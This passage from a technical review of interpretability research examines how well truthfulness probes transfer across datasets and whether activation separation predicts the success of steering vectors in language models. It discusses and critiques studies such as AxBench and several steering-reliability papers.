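| LAT, based on principal components | 77.3% | 80.1% | 0.629 |

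F1 falls when a probe misses hallucinations or raises false alarms. Single-layer logistic regression had an accuracy of 71%, but the figures in the table imply that it caught fewer than a quarter of the general hallucinations.

Scores on question answering were a poor predictor of scores on general hallucinations. The first five probes differed by only 1.7 percentage points on question answering but by 13.6 on general hallucinations. LAT scored about 15 points below them on question answering, yet it transferred better than either single-layer probe. Combining layers greatly improved both kinds of regression, while the nonlinear method improved little on linear regression across all layers.

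*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found an even sharper failure when statements were negated. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but on negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. These probes may have detected whether the two things in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" match in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true.

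In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked well on negated statements. Accuracy on the original statements was nearly perfect at both depths, so here too, separation on the training task didn't predict transfer and couldn't have shown which layer to choose.

Greater differences between datasets can also reverse a probe's predictions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and the probes for five types of truth also worked well on one another's data. But a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, so a direction that works broadly can exist even when training on a single dataset doesn't find it.

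### What predicts transfer

The variety of the training data seems to be a better guide to how well a probe will transfer than the probe's accuracy on that data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on city locations, and attributed this to the wider range of topics in the definitions.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate truthfulness probe for each of several tasks and found that pairs of probes with more similar weights tended to do better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. Weight similarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35). It is also of limited use for predicting transfer, because computing it requires labels for the new task, and a researcher who has those labels can test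 the old probe directly.

A probe trained on other data can outperform one trained on the target task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama 3.1 8B trained on simple factual statements generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may be clearer examples of truth than exam questions, many of which the model might be unable to answer.

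*Latent Undertow* (2026) used a stricter test. It trained each type of probe on 28 of 29 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every dataset. The best type of probe overall was not the best on every dataset. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that an AI agent reads, a linear probe caught the largest share of positive cases and a more complex type called MultiMax caught the smallest. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contained both positives and negatives, so for the others the test could measure accuracy at a fixed cutoff but not how well a probe ranked positives above negatives.

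### Graph probing

A probe can also use the relationships between the entries of an activation instead of their values. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this graph probing in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They measure how strongly each pair of entries in a layer's activation is correlated from token to token over a whole text, then train a linear or nonlinear probe on the table of correlations. Their "neurons" are entries of the layer's output, as in the brain-imaging study in the previous section.

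The main task was to predict perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The researchers used about 10,000 texts for each model, mostly between 256 and 1,024 tokens long, and held out a fifth of them. In the three smallest models, graph probes explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 39% to 43% for probes trained on activations. Graph probes that used only the strongest 1% of the correlations still explained more than 60%.

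Part of this advantage may come from the amount of information in the input. Pythia-160M has 768 entries per layer, so the correlation table has nearly 590,000 cells. The table also summarises changes over the whole text, and perplexity is a property of the whole text. The result doesn't show that correlations would better detect a property of a single statement.

In a second experiment closer to that question, Zheng and colleagues paired the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test common misconceptions, with true and false answers. In three small models, graph probes were up to 9.73% more accurate than activation probes and CCS at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The dataset has about seven answers per question, so a random split would put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. Both kinds of probe could benefit from this, and the graph probes' advantage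 might be larger or smaller on new questions.

The researchers also checked whether the correlation tables formed groups. For each question, they added the average similarity among true answers to that among false answers, then subtracted twice the average similarity between true and false answers. The result was positive for more than 80% of questions, which they interpret as evidence that true and false answers produce different patterns.

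However, their formula includes each table's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose a question has three true and three false answers, and any two different tables have a similarity of 0.9. Each within-class average is then (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.933, and the result is 2 × 0.933 − 2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07, even though the classes don't differ. If the team's code follows the formula as written, a positive value is weak evidence of separate groups. The probe's held-out accuracy is better evidence, but it comes from a random split of one dataset. Other probes have failed to transfer between datasets, so graph probes also need testing on different ones.

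## Whether separation predicts how well steering works

If well-separated activations made better steering vectors, a researcher could tell from the training data whether steering was worth trying. Several studies have measured both separation and steering success across dozens of behaviours. Most find that steering works better for behaviours whose activations are better separated, but part of the correlation may come from how these studies set the steering strength.

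### Steerability as a slope

Most of these studies measure steerability, as defined in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). Each test question has a target answer and an alternative. The model's preference is the target's logit minus the alternative's, where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The researchers add the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, average the preference over all questions at each strength, and fit a straight line to the averages. Steerability is the slope of that line.

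Suppose the preference on one question is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at a strength of 1. The slope is 1.5. If the model could only answer with the target or the alternative, the probability of the target would rise from 27% to 62% and then 88%. But a positive slope doesn't guarantee that steering changes the answer. If the preference starts at −6 and steering raises it to −4.5, the model still picks the alternative.

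A dataset's steerability is the average slope of its questions. If three questions have a slope of 2 and one has a slope of −1, the average is 1.25, which makes steering look successful even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on a quarter of the questions.

### Questions that respond in reverse

Tan and colleagues measured these individual slopes on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with contrastive activation addition (CAA), at one layer per model. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several, nearly half of the questions were "anti-steerable", meaning their slopes were negative. In datasets where steering worked poorly, the slopes often fell into two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative.

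Some of this comes from the answer letters. Suppose a vector raises the preference for the target by 1 per unit of strength, but also raises the preference for B over A by 1.5. The slope is then 2.5 when the target is B and −0.5 when it is A. Steering has the reverse effect on the half of the questions where the target is A, although the average slope is still 1.

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters A and B in the training data, which should have cancelled their average effect, but steering still often worked better towards one letter. It worked better towards B in a dataset about accepting correction and towards A in one about self-awareness. Some datasets showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". In many others, most of the variation in how well steering worked remained unexplained.

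Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks rather than raw values, of 0.77. The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which gave later studies a reason to look for an explanation in the training activations. But a comparison of only two models is limited evidence that the model matters less than the dataset.

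They also tested vectors on prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. If a dataset's vector steered well under the original prompts, it usually did under the new ones too, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's answers more. This could be a practical problem, because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

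### Seven kinds of training prompt

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Their seven prompt types combined up to three elements: an answer attached to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

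All seven prompt types increased the average preference for the target, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector with no consistent effect would score about 50%, so steering essentially failed on the worst datasets. The measure counts small and large changes in the wrong direction equally, so it doesn't show how much harm the failures would do.

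Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to work on the same datasets. In the thesis that extends this work, Braun reports correlations above 0.8 between the results of many pairs of prompt types. These were much weaker for individual questions, and some were negative. A question that one vector steers the wrong way may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour.

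The team then compared steering with the geometry of the training activations, using only prompts that had an answer attached but no instruction or examples. Steering had larger average effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way when a dataset's pair differences pointed in more similar directions (a higher mean cosine). The same was true when its classes overlapped less along the steering vector (a higher d′). All these correlations were statistically significant, according to the thesis.

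However, the prompt types also provide a rough test of whether agreement between pair differences causes reliable steering. Adding instructions or examples made the pair differences agree much more, but it did not make steering more reliable. With instructions and no attached answer, the average of 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector in most datasets.

This is evidence against a simple causal link, but the experiment has confounds. Within each dataset, all the positive prompts share one instruction and all the negative prompts share another, so the differences may agree because they reflect those instructions rather than because the model represents the behaviour more consistently. The test questions also matched the format of the attached-answer prompts, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.

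### When one direction is not enough

Braun attributes the failures to CAA adding the same vector to every activation. This works well if every input needs about the same shift to move from one behaviour to the other. If instead half of the inputs need a shift of (4, 1) and half need (−4, 1), the average is (0, 1), which lacks the larger component of both shifts.

The pair differences in this example have a mean cosine of 0.24 with their average. The toy refusal data gave the same value when each pair contained different letters, but there the average was exactly the right steering vector because only the effect of the letters had cancelled. A low mean cosine can therefore mean that averaging removed irrelevant differences or that it removed something steering needs, and the activations alone aren't enough to tell which.

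Braun also found that the lengths of the pair differences clustered around a typical value within each dataset, with a similar relative spread for behaviours that were easy or hard to steer. This suggests that inputs needing very different steering strengths are not the main problem. But the differences were typically about twice as long as their average vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Much more of each difference therefore cancels out in the averaging when the behaviour is hard to steer.

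Braun concludes that some behaviours need a more flexible method than adding one fixed vector, and that better training data is unlikely to help. Braun doesn't test one, so this remains a hypothesis. Braun also acknowledges that separation may not cause good steering, since both might result from the model representing a behaviour along one consistent direction.

### Thirty-eight datasets and six models

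Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to newer models and more measures. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 are about personality and opinions, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. The six models come from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and have 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each dataset, they used half the questions to build a CAA vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure steerability. They repeated this at different layers and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

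Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The correlations in the table are also Pearson correlations.

| Measure | Range across the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean cosine | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
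| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset amounts to subtracting each dataset's average from its values before computing the correlation. This leaves the variation between layers, so the result indicates how well a measure could help choose a layer for a given behaviour. Controlling for layer subtracts each layer's average instead, so the result indicates how well the measure distinguishes behaviours that are easy to steer from hard ones at the same depth.

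Choosing a layer mainly requires ranking the options, and the signal-to-noise ratio does this less well. With dataset controlled, its Spearman correlation with steering performance is 0.56 overall and only 0.43 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Pearson correlation is higher, at 0.74, which suggests that a few layers with very high values of both quantities contribute much of it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor of how well steering works, but without the controls, the mean cosine has a slightly higher Spearman correlation in all six models. The two measures are about equally good predictors.

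Intrinsic dimension is a poor predictor of how well steering works. The correlation nearly disappears after controlling for layer, so differences between layers probably explain much of it. Its sign also depends on the type of dataset. Behaviours whose pair differences vary in more directions are easier to steer in the truthfulness and safety datasets, but slightly harder in the personality datasets.

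### Longer vectors have larger effects

Part of the correlation between separation and steerability may be built into the method. For small changes, the slope that measures steerability is about u·μ, where μ is the steering vector and u is the direction to which the later layers are sensitive. Doubling the length of μ without changing its direction therefore doubles steerability. It also raises the signal-to-noise ratio, which contains the squared length of μ.

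Braun multiplies the original vector by the chosen strength, as do Bhattarai and Alhanai, so a strength of 1 changes the activations more in some datasets than in others. A researcher could remove this effect by scaling every vector to the same length before measuring steerability. If separation still predicted the slope, differences in vector length couldn't explain the relationship.

On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated steerability with the squared length of μ alone. In the Qwen and Gemma models, this predicted steerability nearly as well as the full signal-to-noise ratio did, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio. But in the two Llama models, the correlations for squared length were only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing by the spread of the activations matters in the Llama models, perhaps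 because activations in their later layers are larger overall.

In Braun's results, a smaller share of questions moved in the wrong direction in datasets with better separation. This is also hard to explain by the length of the steering vector. In the linear approximation, a longer vector increases every effect in proportion but doesn't change its sign, so the share should stay the same. The link between separation and this share therefore deserves more weight than the link between separation and the size of the slope.

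*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the mean activation difference with how well the steered model expressed each of 50 behaviours, and found almost no relationship. A large gap between class means therefore isn't enough to predict good steering. This result doesn't directly contradict the other studies, because the size of the gap doesn't account for the spread within each class. The study also measured the quality of the expressed behaviour rather than the slope, so it might have missed a mechanical effect of vector length on the slope.

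### A test with a known direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that high separation indicates that the steering vector has found the true direction of the behaviour. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they generated artificial activations from the formula

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the direction to recover, and the other vᵢ are features that act as noise. Only 20 to 120 of the noise features, chosen at random, are active in any one activation. The average value of α differs between the two classes by 0.2 to 1.8, while the noise has the same distribution in both. The artificial activations have between 512 and 5,120 dimensions.

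They generated 400 pairs for each combination of settings, computed the difference of means, and measured its cosine with v₀. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, −0.33 with the number of active noise features (their measure of sparsity), and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. They interpret this as evidence that the ratio tracks recovery of the true direction rather than the general structure of the features.

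Much of the 0.91, however, follows from the arithmetic of averages. Let g be the gap, N the total variance of the two classes and n the number of pairs. If the noise is independent and the features barely overlap, the difference of means has a squared length of about g² + N/n. The first term comes from the true direction and the second from noise that averaging hasn't removed. Dividing by N gives the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = g²/N + 1/n, and the cosine with the true direction then satisfies

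cos² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.01 gives about 0.87. Every run uses the same number of pairs, so a higher SNR almost has to mean better recovery.

The correlation with sparsity is weaker partly because of the settings used. The gap varies by a factor of 9, so its square varies by a factor of 81, while the number of active features varies only sixfold. If the gap had stayed fixed, the number of active features would have explained much more of the variation in the ratio.

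The experiment also covers only one source of error in a steering vector, random noise from a limited sample. Braun's results suggest that this noise is a minor problem for real vectors. In most of the 36 datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which somewhat inflates the agreement, but many hard-to-steer datasets still seem to have stable vectors.

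Systematic errors are more serious. If every refusal in the training set ends in A and every compliant answer in B, the signal-to-noise ratio could be very high, but more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The artificial data can't contain this error because its noise is unrelated to the class. It also doesn't include a model's later layers or output, so it can't be used to test whether recovering the true direction improves steering.

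### Using separation to choose a vector

None of these studies gives a cut-off above which steering is likely to work. A correlation of 0.76 means that a linear prediction from the signal-to-noise ratio explains about 58% of the variation in steerability. The typical prediction error is still about 65% as large as the error from always guessing the average. To set a useful cut-off, a researcher would need to choose it using some behaviours and models, then report how often it fails on others. The researcher would also have to specify the number of training pairs, n, since random noise alone adds about 1/n to the ratio.

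The evidence is also less precise than the number of observations suggests. If Bhattarai and Alhanai used all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they had 1,216 observations for that model, but these came from only 38 datasets, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74 for the correlation. With 38 independent observations, it would be about 0.48 to 0.83. The relationship would still be clear, but differences between the measures would be much less certain.

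Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlational and note that they tested only one steering method, on multiple-choice questions. A vector that changes a model's preference between two answer letters might have less effect on free-form text, or might make that text less fluent. Bhattarai and Alhanai vary separation directly only in the artificial data. To vary it in a real model, one could build several vectors for the same behaviour from equally large sets of pairs, some with high agreement and some with low. One could then scale the vectors to the same length and test them on the same questions.

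Separation may still help narrow down which layers to steer. A researcher can collect activations from all 32 layers by running the model once on each training prompt. Measuring steerability at seven strengths in every layer takes 193 runs per test question, one without steering and six for each layer. The researcher could use the signal-to-noise ratio to pick a few promising layers and measure steerability only in those. For a single layer, however, a researcher who already has labelled questions is better off measuring steerability directly.

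### Differences between models

Most of this evidence concerns CAA in a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The results differed greatly between models, so the dataset alone may not determine whether steering works.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with examples and used to replace an activation in a prompt without any. The researchers compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that reached various fractions of the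 five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because they use the best result from many settings. Even then, about a quarter of the combinations for function vectors reached less than half the accuracy that five examples provide. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks.

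The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On TruthfulQA, it raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. Of the ten models tested, only Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B improved noticeably.

Da Silva and colleagues didn't measure separation, so their results can't show whether it would have predicted the failures. They compared features of the models' architectures, such as the number of layers and attention heads, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer. Some failures may come from assumptions specific to each method. Function vectors, for example, are based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry most of the information about a task. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of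 the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

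## Studies that test reading and steering together

Bhattarai and Alhanai found that better-separated behaviours tend to be easier to steer, but they used only one steering method. Other studies keep the models and concepts fixed and compare methods or directions, testing each as both a detector and a way to change the output. They find that a good detector is often a poor steering vector.

### AxBench

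*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Rumbelow used for concept detection, also tests steering. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included each concept, and the negative examples were ordinary responses from the model under study. Most methods learned one direction per concept from 144 examples. The detection test also contained hard negatives, in which a related word has a different meaning.

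To test steering, the researchers added the direction to the residual stream while the model followed ten ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The team tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported the score on the other five. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

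| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

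ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and steer a concept. The top three methods for detection are statistically indistinguishable on that task, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. Across the eight methods that use activations, the Spearman correlation between detection and steering scores is only about 0.29. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, steers better than all eight.

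The two SAE rows are the closest comparison because both use features from the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Detection scores are also a poor guide to which layer to steer. In the smaller model, the difference of means had an AUROC of about 0.95 at both layers, but its steering score was 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20.

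The probe's low steering score may partly come from how the benchmark sets steering strength. For each method, it uses multiples of the highest score the method's direction gave on the detection data. Probes tend to avoid directions in which activations vary a lot, so their highest scores may be lower, and the benchmark may have tested them at weaker strengths.

Later AxBench results show that scores depend heavily on tuning. Wu and colleagues scored 0.64 on Gemma 2 2B with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model, and 0.867 for a small trained module called a shift adapter. The prompting result is more stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) measured 1.079 on the 9-billion-parameter model, close to the original score of about 1.07. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes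 the low ranking of SAEs and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that its method, HARP, beat SAE features at both detecting ten AxBench concepts and steering towards them. The steering scores were 0.20 for HARP and 0.02 for SAE features. The detection and steering rankings agree, but with only two methods, that would happen half the time by chance.

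### The best probe and the best steering vector

The two tilted ellipses described earlier show why the best probe may not be the best steering vector. One ellipse lies 2 units to the right of the other, so the difference of means points right. The best probe points across the ellipses, where there is little noise, so it is about 45 degrees from the difference of means.

If the later layers respond only to horizontal movement, a push along the probe's direction has about 71% of the effect of a push of the same length along the difference of means. Pushing along the probe's direction also moves the activation vertically, which could have side effects.

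Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two, using the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

where μ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noise, like the probe in the example. As λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two properties, truthfulness and sentiment. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength so that each one changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

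Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times the average variance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe directions were.

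How well the best probe direction steers a model depends on the property. For truthfulness, it changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well. Some directions between the two steered sentiment 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering.

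They also used linear maps to transfer directions between models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own vector. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probe weights to directions that strongly affect later layers. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore put some weight on directions that help with detection but have little effect on the output.

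### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

The logit lens shows which tokens a model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. It takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which gives every token a score. It needs no training or labels.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared the lens with steering on 12 tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each function vector was the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. This is simpler than the attention-head version that Da Silva and colleagues tested.

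Each task had eight phrasings, and Nadaf tested vectors from each phrasing on the other seven, for a total of 4,032 pairs. Most vectors transferred well. In the Llama base model, accuracy on antonyms was 74% with both the original phrasing and new ones, though accuracy on Spanish translation fell from 83% to 66%. The cosine similarity between the vectors from two phrasings was almost useless for predicting transfer, explaining at most 1.1% more of the variation once the task was known.

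Nadaf then counted the combinations of task and model in which each method exceeded 10% accuracy. The lens succeeded if the answer was among its top ten tokens.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Contrary to Nadaf's expectation, cases where steering worked and the lens failed were more common than the reverse. For capital cities in the Llama base model, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

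A trained probe might still succeed. The lens can only detect information along the directions that the output matrix uses. If that matrix responds only to the second entry of an activation, the lens can't detect anything in the first, but a probe trained on labels could. The lens also tests for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas a probe could detect the task of naming a capital. But the unsteered prompts contained no worked examples, so the vector may have added information that their activations didn't contain.

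Two further decoders gave mixed results. A tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's activations before applying the output matrix, closed only 1 of the 14 gaps listed for this check (the table lists 10). But Nadaf's version could only rescale and shift each entry separately, so it couldn't recover information that the output matrix reads from a different combination of entries. A small nonlinear probe, tested on new inputs and compared with a control trained on shuffled labels, found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. Nadaf concludes that the information in those five was encoded nonlinearly, but the study didn't train an ordinary linear probe, which might have found it too.

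The scoring raises a more serious problem. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so after successful steering it should give the right capital there. But in the Llama base model, its accuracy after steering never exceeded 7.8% at any layer, possibly because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. When the task was to name a word's first letter, a model could apparently pass the steering test by repeating the word, which contains that letter. This task accounts for 3 of the 10 gaps.

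### Instruction vectors

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to identify which task OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had been given. Each prompt contained an instruction, such as to state an adjective's antonym, followed by a word. The researchers collected the activations at the instruction's last token, which they called instruction vectors, for many rewordings of each task. A linear probe identified the task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy, both in base models and in models trained to follow instructions. Rewordings of a task probably share telltale words such as "antonym", and the study did not test an untrained model to measure how much of the accuracy comes from vocabulary.

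The team then used patching to test whether these activations affect the answer. They replaced the instruction with a filler token and inserted the recorded activation at that position. If the activation encodes the instruction, the correct answer should rank higher among the model's possible next tokens.

Patching two layers together typically helped more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, when the question was whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together had a large effect, but patching them separately had a much smaller one. The main measure was reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth. Because it rises fastest near the top of the ranking, it could create this pattern by itself, but the pattern also appeared in the raw token scores.

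One possible reason is that a patch at layer 7 cannot affect the attention heads in earlier layers, while a patch at layer 3 lacks the information the model would have added from the instruction by layer 7. Whatever the cause, a researcher who patches one layer at a time could underestimate how much the model uses the instruction vectors.

The researchers also traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Different instructions involved similar attention heads in early layers but different ones in later layers. The researchers conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", determining which later parts of the model process the question. The tracing involved no interventions, so it is weaker evidence than the patching.

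They also argue that base models form these vectors but use them to select circuits only after instruction training. If that is right, training can change how a model uses a representation while the representation's linear separability stays about the same.

### Successful and failed agents

In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found separable classes that also produced useful steering vectors. They recorded activations from language models acting as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, in four simulated environments. Some vectors contrast successful attempts with failed ones, and others contrast useful steps with repeated or invalid steps from the same failed attempt.

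For each new task, the method retrieves the eight most similar past tasks and computes the top principal component of their contrasts. It adds this vector to three layers, limiting the strength so that the model's predictions don't change too much. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B and the accuracy of linear classifiers on each kind of contrast.

| Environment | Accuracy, whole attempts | Accuracy, steps | Score without steering | Score with steering |
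|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.6% | 99.99% | 30.6 | 40.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 88.5% | 99.9% | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 93.4% | 99.8% | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 18.8 | 19.0 |

Steering helped noticeably in two environments and made almost no difference in the other two, although the classes were highly separable in all four. The near-perfect accuracy on steps isn't surprising, because repeated commands and error messages are visible in the text.

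Steering raised the average score across the environments from 28.1 to 31.4 in Qwen3-4B, from 30.6 to 36.3 in Qwen3-8B and from 22.6 to 28.9 in MiniCPM3-4B. Written workflows in the prompt worked better than steering, with averages of 34.2, 37.9 and 32.7. Combining the two worked best, with averages of 37.6, 41.9 and 34.5.

Some of the gains are uncertain. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, which would give the 9.7-point gain in Qwen3-4B a standard error of about 6 points. The 17-point gain in Qwen3-8B is clearer.

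Two of the controls use one fixed vector for the whole dataset. Contrastive activation addition lowered the average score in all three models, by 4 to 11 points, and Mass-Mean changed it by about 2 points or less. The retrieval-based method therefore does improve on a fixed vector, but it differs from the controls in several ways at once, including how it builds the vector and selects past tasks. The study also didn't test a random vector under the same strength limit, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the vector's direction.

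### Four combinations

In the table, whether a property is readable or steerable depends on the methods that researchers tried. On AxBench, for example, the same probe reads many concepts well but steers them poorly, while ReFT-r1 steers them much better.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Correctness, abstention, some agent tasks | An error pattern in medical questions |
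| Not readable with the decoders tried | At most 5 of Nadaf's 72 cases | 1 of Nadaf's 72 cases |

The evidence is strongest for properties that can be both read and steered. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correct answers from 200 questions and steered six models on 617 others. In every model, the effect was at least 4 percentage points larger than with control directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" in response to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for random directions with the same side effect. In two of the three models, the probe's direction worked about as well as the difference of means.

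*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a case where a probe could read a property but steering failed. On medical questions, the probe's confidence on an example did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). About 88% of the difference between the classes overlapped with information the model needed for the task, and erasing the property lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A fixed vector that targets the error may therefore also disrupt information the model needs to answer, though a more selective intervention might still work.

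There is less evidence for steering without readability. Five of Nadaf's cases still fit this pattern after all three decoders were tried, but they have the scoring problems described above. A stronger test would train a linear probe at the layer being steered and judge both methods by the same standard for a correct answer. The one case where both methods failed is even harder to interpret, because the model may lack the information or the methods may have missed it.

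### Unused and transformed directions

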